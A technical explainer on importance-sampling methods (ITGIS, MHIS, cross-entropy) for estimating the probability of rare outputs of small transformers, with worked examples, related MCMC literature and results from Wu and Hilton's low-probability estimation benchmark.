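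The cross-entropy method, an older way to choose a proposal from a simple family, uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. As *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) explains, it picks the family member q that minimises KL(p_F‖q), where p_F is the zero-variance proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that this divergence governs the required number of draws.

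Minimising KL(p_F‖q) is the same as maximising the average of ln q(x) over failing inputs. When positions are independent under q, ln q(x) is a sum with one term for each position. The best q_i(v) is therefore the share of failing inputs that have v at position i, with each input weighted by its probability under p, and computing it requires no temperature. In the 20-position example, failing inputs have 12.07 helpful tokens on average, so the cross-entropy method would set the probability of a helpful token to 0.60. ITGIS reaches that value only if the tester chooses T = 0.38.

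However, the method needs failing inputs before it can fit a proposal that finds them. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes the usual solution, which approaches the failure region in levels. Each round draws a batch from the current proposal, ranks the inputs by how close they come to failure, and sets a temporary threshold that only the closest pass. The method then fits the next proposal to those inputs, weighted by p(x)/q(x), and repeats until the threshold reaches actual failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), which uses the method to look for crashes in simulated driving, usually keeps the closest 1% to 20% of each batch.

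The cross-entropy method has little data for fitting token probabilities. Keeping the best 10% of 256 inputs leaves about 26 examples from which to estimate 48,262 probabilities at each position. Most tokens don't appear in those examples and would get probability 0, which violates the condition that q must cover the failure region, unless the tester mixes some of p back in. The cross-entropy method doesn't need gradients, but ITGIS has the advantage here because a gradient scores every token in the vocabulary, while the cross-entropy method can learn only from tokens it has drawn.

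### A token swap is a large step

Errors in the gradient scores leave the estimate unbiased but raise its variance, and they can be large.

The models in Wu and Hilton's experiments use GELU units, which pass large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduce large negative ones to nearly zero. Suppose one unit contributes 5 · GELU(z) to the target logit, z is currently −4, and putting a certain token at position i would raise z to 4. The swap would add 20 to the logit, but the gradient predicts a change of −0.02 because GELU is almost flat at −4. This error matters especially for rare outputs, because a mechanism that produces one may well be inactive on nearly every ordinary input.

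Averaging over a batch helps somewhat. If the other tokens in one of the 256 inputs have already switched the unit on, the token's gradient on that input is about 40. The batch average is then about 0.16, which at T = 1 raises the token's odds by 17% in the next round. If no input in the batch switches the unit on, the token's average gradient is zero.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of one-hot gradients. It studies how to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Cardoso et al. examined the ranking used by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that finds jailbreak prompts by swapping in tokens with favourable one-hot gradients. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier searches and tried 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens ranked best by gradient and 64 from the model's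 next-token predictions. They then checked where the swaps that raised the activation fell in the gradient ranking.

Within the top 1,024 ranks, a better rank hardly made a swap more likely to succeed, though the best ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens succeeded more often. The swaps drawn from the model's predictions also revealed a systematic error. Some of the successful ones ranked at the very bottom, where most of the tokens were punctuation or formatting.

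These results suggest that one-hot gradients carry a real but noisy signal. Unlike GCG, ITGIS averages them over thousands of inputs, which should remove noise that varies from input to input but cannot remove a consistent bias against punctuation. The comparison is also imperfect because Cardoso and colleagues measured internal features, many of which respond to only a few tokens, and an output logit may well vary more smoothly.

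Other evidence comes from attribution patching, an interpretability method that uses a gradient to predict how a model's output would change if one internal activation took the value it has on a different input. Making the replacement and running the model gives the exact effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared predicted and exact effects on two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7, but for π0.5 it was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. The accuracy of first-order estimates on one model is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on another.

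Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of such a prediction into two parts:

error = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from curvature at the point where it is made. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Including the quadratic term for the whole network, in five small steps, reduced the error by up to 82% on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B.

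The same expansion applies to a token swap, where δ has a 1 at the new token, a −1 at the old one and zeros elsewhere. ITGIS is attractive mainly because one backward pass scores all 1.6 million combinations of token and position. The correction would remove this advantage, because the quadratic term needs a separate computation for each substitution. A tester could correct only the few tokens with the highest scores, as Zhang and Wang correct only the estimates they flag as unreliable. But this would miss tokens like the one in the GELU example, whose scores are wrongly close to zero.

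*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures some effects exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the remaining estimates. For token swaps, each exact measurement would require a forward pass, which ITGIS could otherwise use for another sample.

### Tokens that matter only in combination

Even perfect scores would not help with some behaviours. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the input match.

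Suppose each of the last two positions holds one of 100 equally likely tokens, and the target logit is 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the model outputs the target token exactly when they match, so that μ = 0.01, which is not rare but keeps the arithmetic easy. If we write the logit as 10 times the sum, over all tokens, of the product of their two one-hot entries, the gradient for "cat" at the first of the two positions is 10 if the second holds "cat" and 0 otherwise. Its average over p is 0.1, and every other token gets the same score. Equal scores produce no tilt, so apart from sampling noise ITGIS continues to draw from p. The Boltzmann tilt on the whole input, r, would produce a match in 99.6% of draws at T = 1.

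The logit in this example is linear in each row, so the scores are exact, and the method fails because it samples positions independently. The cross-entropy method does no better. Every token is equally common among the matching pairs, so its best fit is again p. That fit minimises KL(p_F‖q) among independent-token proposals, so none of them improves on naive sampling by that measure.

The mean-field objective is higher for a proposal that gives worse estimates than p. A proposal that nearly always draws "cat" at both positions has an expected logit of about 10 and a KL penalty of about 2 · ln 100 ≈ 9.2, for a total of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for p. This proposal produces a hit on almost every draw, but it covers only one of the 100 matching pairs, so its typical estimate is about a hundredth of the true probability. KL(q‖r) penalises a proposal for drawing inputs that are rare under r, and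 much less for leaving out common ones. With T below 0.1, ITGIS would also tend toward such a proposal, because small random differences between the scores would grow from round to round.

Real token distributions are less symmetrical. If "the" made up 30% of each position, it would get a score of 3 and ITGIS would favour the pair "the the", but it would then sample other matching pairs less often. Wu and Hilton suspect that interactions between tokens are more common in larger models, and ARC presents MHIS, which can represent these interactions, as the remedy.

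### Target logit or margin

The output depends on the margin, which is the target logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens:

Δ_t(x) = M_t(x) − max_{i≠t} M_i(x)

The failure region is the set of inputs with a positive margin. The token from the first section adds 2 to the target logit and 3 to its strongest rival, so it lowers the margin by 1. A second token that adds 1 to the target and takes 1 from the rival raises the margin by 2. At T = 1, tilting by the target logit raises the first token's probability relative to the second's by a factor of e ≈ 2.7, while tilting by the margin raises the second's relative to the first's by a factor of e³ ≈ 20.

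Both of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers use the raw target logit, though another of their estimators, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the margin. Parulekar and Liu chose the margin as the score for their sampler, which searches the model's internal activations instead of its input tokens.

ITGIS could use the margin with almost no extra computation, because a single backward pass gives the margin's gradient, which is the gradient of the target logit minus that of the strongest rival. However, the strongest rival would change from input to input, so the averaged score would mix the effects on many different rivals. The target token's log-probability would be smoother, because it takes all rivals into account at once. Like the target logit, either score would still tilt sampling towards inputs deep inside the failure region.

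## Markov chains over whole token sequences

MHIS gives up independent positions and tilts each whole input by its target logit:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z

This is the distribution r that ITGIS approximates with independent positions.

Drawing samples from q is difficult. ITGIS needs only a list of 48,262 probabilities for each position, but q assigns a separate probability to each of the more than 10¹⁵⁴ sequences of 33 tokens, and the constant Z is a sum over all of them. However, one run of the model gives p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) for any single input, so a tester can compute the ratio of two inputs' probabilities under q without knowing Z. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs only these ratios.

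### The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before. Metropolis–Hastings builds a chain that, in the long run, visits each state as often as a chosen distribution π prescribes. The algorithm came out of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in 1953, and Hastings generalised it in 1970. From the current state x, it takes the following steps:

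1. Suggest a new state x' at random. Write φ(x'|x) for the probability of suggesting x' from x.
2. Compute the ratio r = π(x')φ(x|x') / (π(x)φ(x'|x)).
3. Move to x' with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at x and record it again.

Since π appears on both sides of the fraction, any unknown constant in it cancels.

Suppose π makes state B three times as probable as state A. If the chain proposes B from A as often as it proposes A from B, it always accepts a move from A to B and accepts a move from B to A one time in three. Once it spends three times as long at B as at A, it moves in each direction equally often, so that ratio persists. The φ terms correct for unequal proposal probabilities. If the chain proposes B from A ten times as often as A from B, then r for the move to B falls from 3 to 0.3.

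The general proof is just as short. In the long run, the chain moves from x to x' at the rate

π(x) · φ(x'|x) · min(1, r) = min( π(x)φ(x'|x), π(x')φ(x|x') )

Swapping x and x' leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flows in the two directions balance for every pair of states.

Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, compares the chain to a museum visitor looking at a painting by torchlight during a blackout. The visitor sees only part of the painting at a time, but can move the beam until they have seen all of it. The early states depend heavily on where the chain started, so testers usually discard them, a practice called burn-in. Successive states also resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent draws.

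The size of the moves matters too, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a chain has covered its target distribution. Robert ran a chain on a distribution with several separate peaks. With wide moves, the chain rejected about half of 10,000 proposals and reproduced the distribution well. With moves a tenth as wide, it accepted more than 9,000 but properly explored only one peak.

### One step of MHIS

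In MHIS, π is the tilted distribution q and a state is a whole input. The chain starts from an input drawn from p and makes one single-token move per step:

1. Pick a position i uniformly at random.
2. Take the gradient g(i, v) of the target logit at the current input x, for every token v.
3. Draw a token from the distribution p_i(v) · exp(g(i, v)/T) / C, where C makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting this token at position i gives x'.
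4. Run the model forward and backward on x', compute r, and accept or reject.

Write g' and C' for the gradient and the constant at x'. When we substitute these suggestion probabilities into r, the input probabilities p_i cancel, which leaves

r = exp( (M_t(x') − M_t(x) + g'(i, x_i) − g(i, x'_i)) / T ) · C/C'

Suppose the target logit is exactly linear in row i of the one-hot table when the other rows stay fixed. The gradient for that row is then the same at x and x', so g' = g and C' = C. The logit changes by g(i, x'_i) − g(i, x_i). The exponent is therefore zero, so r = 1 and the chain accepts every move.

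Under q, the probability of v at position i given the other tokens is proportional to p_i(v) · exp(M_t(x with v at position i)/T). In this linear case, step 3 also draws the new token from exactly this distribution. Redrawing one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others is called Gibbs sampling. On a transformer, an exact Gibbs step would take 48,262 forward passes, one for each possible token. MHIS replaces them with one gradient and corrects the error with the acceptance test, so its move is an approximate Gibbs step.

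The tilt in step 3 has the same form as the one in ITGIS, but MHIS uses the gradient at the current input instead of scores averaged over many inputs. MHIS can therefore handle the model that outputs the target token when the last two tokens match. If those tokens are "cat dog", the gradient for the last position is 10 for "cat" and 0 for every other token. At T = 1, a chain that picks this position draws "cat" with probability 99.6%.

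Wu and Hilton run 32 chains in parallel. Each takes 1,024 burn-in steps and then 2,048 recorded steps, which gives 65,536 recorded inputs from 98,304 model calls. If the target logit were linear and the positions did not interact, the input would be an exact draw from q as soon as the chain had redrawn every position. That takes about 135 steps on average for 33 positions, so 1,024 burn-in steps would be more than enough.

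Curvature can slow the chain drastically. Consider again the GELU unit that contributes 5 · GELU(z) to the target logit, and a token v with probability 10⁻⁴ at position i that would raise z from −4 to 4 and the logit by 20. Suppose no other token at that position affects the unit. At T = 1, an exact Gibbs step would switch to v almost every time. But the gradient at x is nearly zero, so MHIS proposes v only about once in 10,000 visits to the position. At x', the unit is active and the gradient is large, so the linear estimate is that removing v would lower the logit by 40, twice the true amount. The reverse move therefore has a tiny probability, which makes r only about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and MHIS nearly always rejects v. A chain that drew its proposals from p_i without using gradients would also propose v about once in 10,000 visits, but it would accept every time.

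### Choosing how strongly to follow the gradient

*Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (Zanella, 2017) studies how strongly a chain's proposals should favour probable states. From state x, the chain proposes a neighbouring state y with probability proportional to h(π(y)/π(x)), for some function h. A constant h ignores π, while h(t) = t favours each neighbour in full proportion to its probability. Zanella shows that if the moves are small and there is no acceptance test, a chain using h(t) = t settles on a distribution proportional to π² instead of π, so the acceptance test must correct a large error. Using h(t) = √t removes this error in the limit of small moves.

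Zanella calls h locally balanced if h(t) = t · h(1/t) for every t, as √t does. He proves that for any other h, some locally balanced function is at least as efficient in the limit of many variables. The proof requires that a single move barely changes the landscape around the current state, which he expects to hold when each variable interacts directly with only a few others. The theorem is only a loose guide for MHIS, because every token in a transformer can influence every later one and an input of 33 tokens is not especially long. *Adaptive random neighbourhood informed Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2021) summarises the evidence as favouring balanced moves over both uninformed and full-strength ones.

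MHIS follows the gradient at full strength. Zanella shows that full strength is right when a move can reach the whole space, and MHIS can move to any token at the chosen position. Full strength therefore gives an exact Gibbs step when the logit is linear. Zanella's warning against full strength concerns moves that can reach only a small neighbourhood.

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, turned Zanella's idea into a practical sampler called Gibbs-With-Gradients. Computing π(y)/π(x) for every neighbour takes a lot of computation, so they estimate all the ratios from one gradient, as MHIS does. The sampler uses these estimates to choose both which position to change and its new value. They motivate this with images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are background, so a sampler that picks pixels at random wastes most of its steps on pixels that will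 not change.

They also derive the half strength directly. If the chain suggests x' with probability proportional to exp((f(x') − f(x))/τ), where f is the log of π up to a constant, then

r = exp( (1 − 2/τ) · (f(x') − f(x)) ) · Z(x)/Z(x')

where Z(x) sums the suggestion weights over all neighbours of x. At τ = 2 the exponent vanishes, and only the ratio of two sums remains, which is close to 1 if the neighbourhoods of x and x' look alike. Applied to the q of MHIS, this rule would weight each of the 1.6 million possible swaps by

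√( p_i(v)/p_i(x_i) ) · exp( (g(i, v) − g(i, x_i)) / (2T) )

In the matching example, choosing the position by gradient helps only a little. Suppose all 33 positions hold one of 100 equally likely tokens. From "cat dog" at T = 1, two swaps create a match, each with weight e⁵ ≈ 148. The other 3,265 swaps leave the logit unchanged and have weight 1. The chain therefore proposes a match on 8% of its steps, compared with 6% for MHIS. Most steps still propose harmless changes to irrelevant tokens, because there are so many of them. The gain should be larger where most changes are harmful, as in Grathwohl and colleagues' images.

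Half strength would help more in the GELU example. If MHIS still chose positions at random but halved the exponent in step 3, it would still propose v only about once in 10,000 visits, but r would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁴, so the chain would always accept v. If the logit were instead linear with the same difference of 20, half strength would propose v on 69% of visits and always accept it, which is almost as good as the exact Gibbs step. This suggests that half strength slows the chain only slightly where the gradient is accurate and can prevent severe slowdowns where it is not.

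Grathwohl and colleagues prove that replacing exact ratios with gradient estimates reduces efficiency by at most a factor

c = exp(−½ · L · D²)

where D is the largest distance a move can cover and L bounds how fast the gradient changes. For an Ising model, a grid of binary variables in which neighbours tend to agree, they get c = 0.67 at a weak interaction strength, whatever the size of the grid. For the GELU unit at T = 1 the same formula gives about e⁻¹²⁸, which guarantees nothing.

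### What experiments found about mixing

Mixing is the speed at which a chain forgets its starting point and covers the target distribution. Grathwohl and colleagues compared Gibbs-With-Gradients with ordinary Gibbs sampling and with the Hamming Ball sampler, another general method for discrete variables:

- On a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that defines a distribution over 784-pixel digit images, the samples came as close to reference samples as those of a specialised sampler that updates all pixels at once. The general methods did not.
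- On Ising models, Gibbs-With-Gradients won in most settings, and its advantage was clearest where the variables interacted strongly.
- On models of two proteins with 276 and 526 amino acids, it gave the best predictions of which amino acids touch when the protein folds. Ordinary Gibbs sampling mixed so slowly on the larger protein that it did worse than a method without any Markov chain.
- When they trained deep networks as models of binary images, 40 steps per training update were enough, compared with 800 for ordinary Gibbs sampling. Training with Gibbs took 9.5 times as long.

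These results show that gradients can speed up mixing considerably, but the variables had between 2 and 256 possible values, far fewer than the 48,262 tokens of a language model. The networks also defined the distributions directly, whereas in MHIS the distribution comes from a logit that the model's developers never trained to have useful gradients over random text.

*Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) points to two limits of Gibbs-With-Gradients. Changing one variable at a time can be slow, and a linear approximation cannot account for interactions between variables that change together. Suppose an input fails only if two particular tokens are both present, and each alone lowers the target logit. A chain of single-token moves has to pass through an improbable input to reach the failing one.

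Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, change many positions at once. From one gradient, their sampler draws a new value for every position independently, at half strength and with a penalty for changing:

probability of v at position i ∝ exp( ½ · (predicted gain in f) − (distance moved)²/(2α) )

For one-hot tokens the squared distance is 2 for every swap, so every change carries the same penalty of 1/α, and the step size α controls how many positions change. The sampler can run without the acceptance test, but the chain then converges to a distribution that differs slightly from π. Zhang and colleagues prove that this difference vanishes as α shrinks if f is quadratic, and that it is small if f is nearly quadratic. For importance sampling it is better to keep the test, because the weights are calculated as if the draws came from q.

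They report that the method beat many popular alternatives on tasks that included language generation. They also give an example in which the gradient cannot guide any sampler. A variable can be −1 or 1, and f(θ) is a multiple of sin(πθ/2). The slope is zero at both points, whatever the multiple, although one value may be far more probable than the other. The GELU unit has a milder form of the same problem, since its slope is almost zero until the right token is in place.

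In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues found that both MHIS and their faster variant gave estimates far from the true probabilities on GPT-2, a larger text model. They suspect that the chain rarely visits the failure region.

### The estimate as a ratio

After the chains have run, MHIS has to convert the recorded inputs into an estimate of μ. The importance weight is

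w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T)

ITGIS computes its normalising constants exactly, position by position, but MHIS does not know Z. It gets an estimate from the same inputs by using the fact that

E_{x~q}[ exp(−M_t(x)/T) ] = Σ_x q(x) · exp(−M_t(x)/T) = Σ_x p(x)/Z = 1/Z

The estimate of Z is therefore one divided by the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T), which is the harmonic mean of exp(M_t(x)/T) over the recorded inputs. Bayesian statisticians use this harmonic-mean identity to estimate similar constants, but it has a poor reputation among them because the estimate's variance can be enormous.

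Putting the two estimates together gives

estimate of μ = Σ_j exp(−M_t(x_j)/T) · 1[M(x_j) = t] / Σ_j exp(−M_t(x_j)/T)

The denominator sums over all recorded inputs and the numerator only over the hits. The estimate is self-normalised and always lies between 0 and 1.

The last line of Wu and Hilton's pseudocode for MHIS averages exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z over the hits. This is q(x)/p(x), the reciprocal of the correct weight. It contradicts their own formula and is evidently a misprint. If half the draws were hits and μ were 10⁻⁷, the resulting probability estimate would average at least 2.5 million.

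A ratio of two averages is not unbiased, even if both averages are. Suppose the n inputs are independent draws from q. Let A be the average of w(x) · 1[x in F] and B the average of w(x), so that their expected values are μ and 1. The estimate is A/B, because Z cancels. Expanding 1/B around 1 and keeping the largest terms gives

bias ≈ μ · Var(B) − Cov(A, B) = (1/n) · E_{x~q}[ w(x)² · (μ − 1[x in F]) ]

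The bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard deviation only as 1/√n, so with enough draws the bias becomes negligible. A Markov chain adds a second bias because it starts from p instead of q, and burn-in reduces this bias but does not remove it. MHIS is therefore unbiased only in the limit of an infinitely long run.

The variance matters more. The same expansion gives, for small μ,

relative variance per draw ≈ 1 + χ²(p_F‖q) + E_{x~q}[ w(x)² · 1[x not in F] ]

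The last term is new, because in ITGIS a miss contributes nothing to the estimate, however large its weight. In MHIS, misses make up almost all of the denominator, so q has to cover ordinary inputs as well as failures. If Q is the probability of a hit under q, the relative variance is at least about 1/Q + 1/(1 − Q), which is never below 4. The proposal p_F, which gives zero variance when Z is known, would be useless here because it produces only hits, so the numerator and denominator would be equal and the estimate would be 1.

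The 20-position example shows how much error this can add. When Z is known, the tilt that raises the probability of a helpful token to 0.6 gives a relative error of 0.8% with 65,536 independent draws. When Z is estimated by the harmonic mean, the formula gives about 490%, a value too large for its underlying approximation to be accurate. About 72% of runs draw no input with fewer than three helpful tokens, although such inputs have 68% of the probability under p. In those runs, the sum in the denominator is about a third of what it should be, so the estimate is about three times too high. The tilted draws cover the failure region well, and almost all the error comes from ordinary inputs that the sampler fails to draw.

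### Correlated draws

The formulas so far assume independent draws. Robert gives the correction for a chain. If successive values have correlations ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on at distances of one step, two steps and further, then n steps are worth only about

n / (1 + 2·(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + …))

independent draws. This is also called an effective sample size, but it measures the loss from correlation, while the n_eff of importance sampling measures the loss from uneven weights. MHIS suffers from both.

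In the matching example at T = 1, the tilted distribution puts 0.45% of its probability on inputs whose last two tokens differ, so 65,536 recorded inputs should include about 290 of them. Only 2 of the 33 positions affect the match. Once a match breaks, it stays broken for about 16 steps on average, until the chain picks one of those positions again, so the 290 inputs come in about 18 runs. Because of this correlation, the relative error of the estimate is about 33%, compared with 6% for the same number of independent draws. About a thirtieth as many independent draws would give the same accuracy.

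A chain changes from one matching pair to another only about once in 7,400 steps, and each chain has only 2,048 recorded steps, so most chains stay on a single pair throughout. This is harmless here because all pairs have the same logit and probability.

### A two-level example

An example with two kinds of input shows the effect of temperature. Ordinary inputs have a target logit of 0, and failures have a logit of 20 and a total probability of 10⁻⁷ under p. Before normalization, the tilt multiplies the probability of failures by exp(20/T). At T = 1 this factor is about 4.9 × 10⁸, which leaves ordinary inputs with about 2% of the probability under q. At T = 0.67 the factor is about 9.2 × 10¹², which leaves them with about one millionth.

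The table gives the results for 65,536 independent draws from q:

| Temperature | Share of failures under q | Expected failures drawn | Expected ordinary inputs drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00055% | 0.36 | nearly all | estimate of 0 in 70% of runs |
| 2.24 | 0.075% | 49 | nearly all | relative error of 14% |
| 1.24 | 50% | 33,000 | 33,000 | relative error of 0.8% |
| 1 | 98% | 64,200 | 1,300 | relative error of 2.8% |
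| 0.67 | 99.9999% | nearly all | 0.07 | estimate of 1 in 93% of runs |

At T = 0.67, most runs contain only failures, so the sums in the numerator and denominator are equal and the estimated probability of a one-in-ten-million event is 1. If a run includes exactly one ordinary input, the estimate drops to about 7 × 10⁻⁹, which is 14 times too low. No possible result is close to the true probability. The sampler now rarely draws ordinary inputs, which causes the same problem that naive sampling had when it could not find failures.

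Failures and ordinary inputs share q equally when

T = (difference in logit) / ln(1/μ)

The best temperature therefore depends on the probability being estimated. For a logit difference of 6.2, the best temperature is 0.67 if μ = 10⁻⁴ but 0.30 if μ = 10⁻⁹. At 0.67, about half of all runs with 65,536 independent draws would return 0 for the rarer output. Wu and Hilton choose one temperature for all the target tokens of a given model and input distribution, and tune it on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are more common than the ones they test. Their temperatures for MHIS range from 0.67 to 3.34.

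In the two-level example, the method of estimating the normalising constant matters a great deal, at least when T is low, although Wu and Hilton remark that it matters little in practice because most of the error comes from other steps. The obvious alternative to the harmonic mean is to average exp(M_t(x)/T) over draws from p. Those draws would almost certainly include no failures, so the estimate of Z would be 1, and the estimate of μ at T = 0.67 would be about 10⁻¹³. This is almost a million times too low, while the harmonic mean gives a result ten million times too high, so a tester would draw opposite conclusions from the two methods. Both fail because p and q hardly overlap.

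The remark may still be right about their experiments. If no chain reaches a failure, the estimate is 0 whatever the value of Z. Their benchmark also applies a fitted correction to each method's outputs before scoring them, which can hide an error in Z that is similar for all target tokens. Real logits also take many values between the two levels, and inputs with these intermediate logits connect ordinary inputs to failures and make the overlap less abrupt. Combining runs at several intermediate temperatures has the same effect.

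Unlike independent draws, a chain also has to cross between the two levels. All 32 chains start from p, so practically all start on ordinary inputs. Suppose 10 of them reach the failures during burn-in and no chain crosses in either direction afterwards. The estimate at T = 1 is (10/22) · e⁻²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. It would be the same if the true probability were 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹², as long as the same number of chains crossed. The recorded inputs contain information about μ only through the fraction of time the chains spend on failures, and the chains have to cross back and forth many times before that fraction stabilizes.

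## Experiments on small transformers with known probabilities

The failure regions in the worked examples were simple enough that μ could be calculated, but nobody can calculate μ for a real transformer. Testing ITGIS and MHIS therefore requires outputs that are too rare for naive sampling to estimate on the methods' budget, but common enough to measure with a much larger one. Wu and Hilton built a benchmark from such outputs.

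### Models, inputs and targets

The three models are transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on C4 (web text) and CodeParrot (Python code). They come with TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, and represent each token internally by 512 numbers. Measuring the true probabilities takes billions of runs, which is only feasible because the models are small.

The inputs come from eight distributions. Hex consists of hexadecimal characters, and the camel, colon and if distributions consist of tokens from Python code. Caps begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with capital letters and punctuation. English and spanish contain words in those languages, and icl follows a repeating pattern, like prompts that test whether a model can learn a rule from context. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and finalised them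 before trying the other four, which guards against overfitting to the distributions used in development.

To get reference values, they drew 2³² inputs from each distribution, ran each model on them and counted how often each token was the output. For each model and distribution, they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. On the hex distribution, only 159 tokens qualified for the 2-layer model and 135 for the 4-layer model, which left 5,926 targets in total instead of 6,144. Each method may make about 2¹⁶ model calls per target. Because the targets are arbitrary tokens, an average over them shows how well a method handles a typical rare token but is weak evidence about how it handles a behaviour that a model acquired through some unusual mechanism.

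Two other methods in the comparison extrapolate from ordinary inputs instead of searching for failing ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the model's activations just before the output layer on n ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and counts how often the target token has the highest logit among all n² ways of recombining the parts. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the margin on ordinary inputs and computes the probability that the margin is positive.

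### The Itakura–Saito loss

The benchmark scores each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = μ / estimate

An exact estimate has r = 1 and a loss of 0. The loss depends only on the ratio r, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at a true probability of 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. With squared error, the rarest targets would hardly count, because an estimate of 0 for a true probability of 10⁻⁹ has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸.

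| Size of error | Loss if the estimate is too high | Loss if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 5.9 | 992 |

For large errors, the loss grows in proportion to the factor by which an estimate is too low, but only with the logarithm of the factor by which it is too high. This suits safety testing, where underestimates are more dangerous. The ratio in the loss is inverted in ARC's blog post, which would penalize overestimates more heavily instead.

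The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a method gets the lowest expected loss by reporting its honest expectation. Suppose a tester is unsure of μ and reports an estimate e. The expected loss is

E[μ]/e + ln e − E[ln μ] − 1

and setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives e = E[μ]. A tester who considers 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ equally likely should therefore report about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The geometric middle, 10⁻⁷, would risk a hundredfold underestimate.

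### The fitted correction

An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, and both importance samplers often return 0. Wu and Hilton therefore pass every estimate x through a correction before scoring it:

x ↦ a · x^c + b

They fit a, b and c separately for each method on each input distribution, minimising the loss. To avoid scoring a fit on the data that produced it, they leave out one target at a time, fit the constants to the others, and score the fit on the target they left out.

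The constants a and c remove systematic errors by fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale, ln a + c · ln x. If a method's estimates were always a thousand times too high, a = 0.001 would correct them completely. If they were always the square of the true probability, c = 0.5 would. The fitted loss therefore measures how much information about μ the estimates contain, and a method can score well even if its raw estimates are badly wrong.

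The constant b replaces the zeros. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and a method returns the exact probability when it is above 10⁻⁷ and 0 when it is below. The best b is then close to the average probability of the targets estimated as 0, about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The average loss is about 0.4, even though half of the estimates are zero.

In this example, b works because every target's probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A target with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would also get a zero, which the correction would turn into the same 2 × 10⁻⁸. Someone testing a new model doesn't know the range in advance. Parulekar and Liu object that the correction needs the true probabilities, which are what a tester is trying to find out. A tester could estimate a and c from more common outputs, whose probabilities naive sampling can measure, but couldn't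 use those outputs to choose b.

### Average losses

The baseline is a constant, the single number that gives the lowest loss when a tester reports it for every target. The averages over the eight distributions are:

| Layers | Constant baseline | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both methods beat the constant on all three models and also beat QLD. GLD was barely better than the constant. The remaining errors are large. A method would score 1.5 if all its corrected estimates were 11 times too high, or all were nearly 4 times too low.

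As the models get deeper, ITGIS's advantage over the constant shrinks from 1.12 with 1 layer to 0.70 with 4, while MHIS's grows from 0.94 to 1.14. ARC attributes ITGIS's decline to stronger curvature and more interactions between tokens in larger models. This explanation fits the results, but there are only three models, and the losses alone cannot distinguish the effect of curvature from that of interactions. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as how they normalise their weights.

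The losses differ greatly between distributions, which the averages don't show. With the 4-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on icl and ITGIS 2.30, but on spanish ITGIS did better, with 1.66 against 2.19 for MHIS. A tester therefore can't safely choose between the methods from model size alone. The MHIS result on icl also shows that a Markov chain can give quite informative estimates on some inputs, since a loss of 0.55 corresponds to errors of about a factor of 3.5 if all are too high and 2.4 if all are too low.

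### What the temperatures suggest

The temperatures that Wu and Hilton chose for MHIS differ by a factor of five across models and distributions. A temperature that works on one kind of input may therefore be far from right on another, and the theory shows how much a bad choice can worsen the estimate.

For ITGIS on hex, the best temperature was 5, the highest tested. An even higher temperature might have done better, so the benchmark may understate what ITGIS can do on hex. But if weaker tilting works better, that suggests the averaged gradients are not very useful there, and raising the temperature further would bring the proposal closer to naive sampling. The tilt at T = 5 need not be weak, though. If a token's score is 20 points above the others, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to each of them by about 55.

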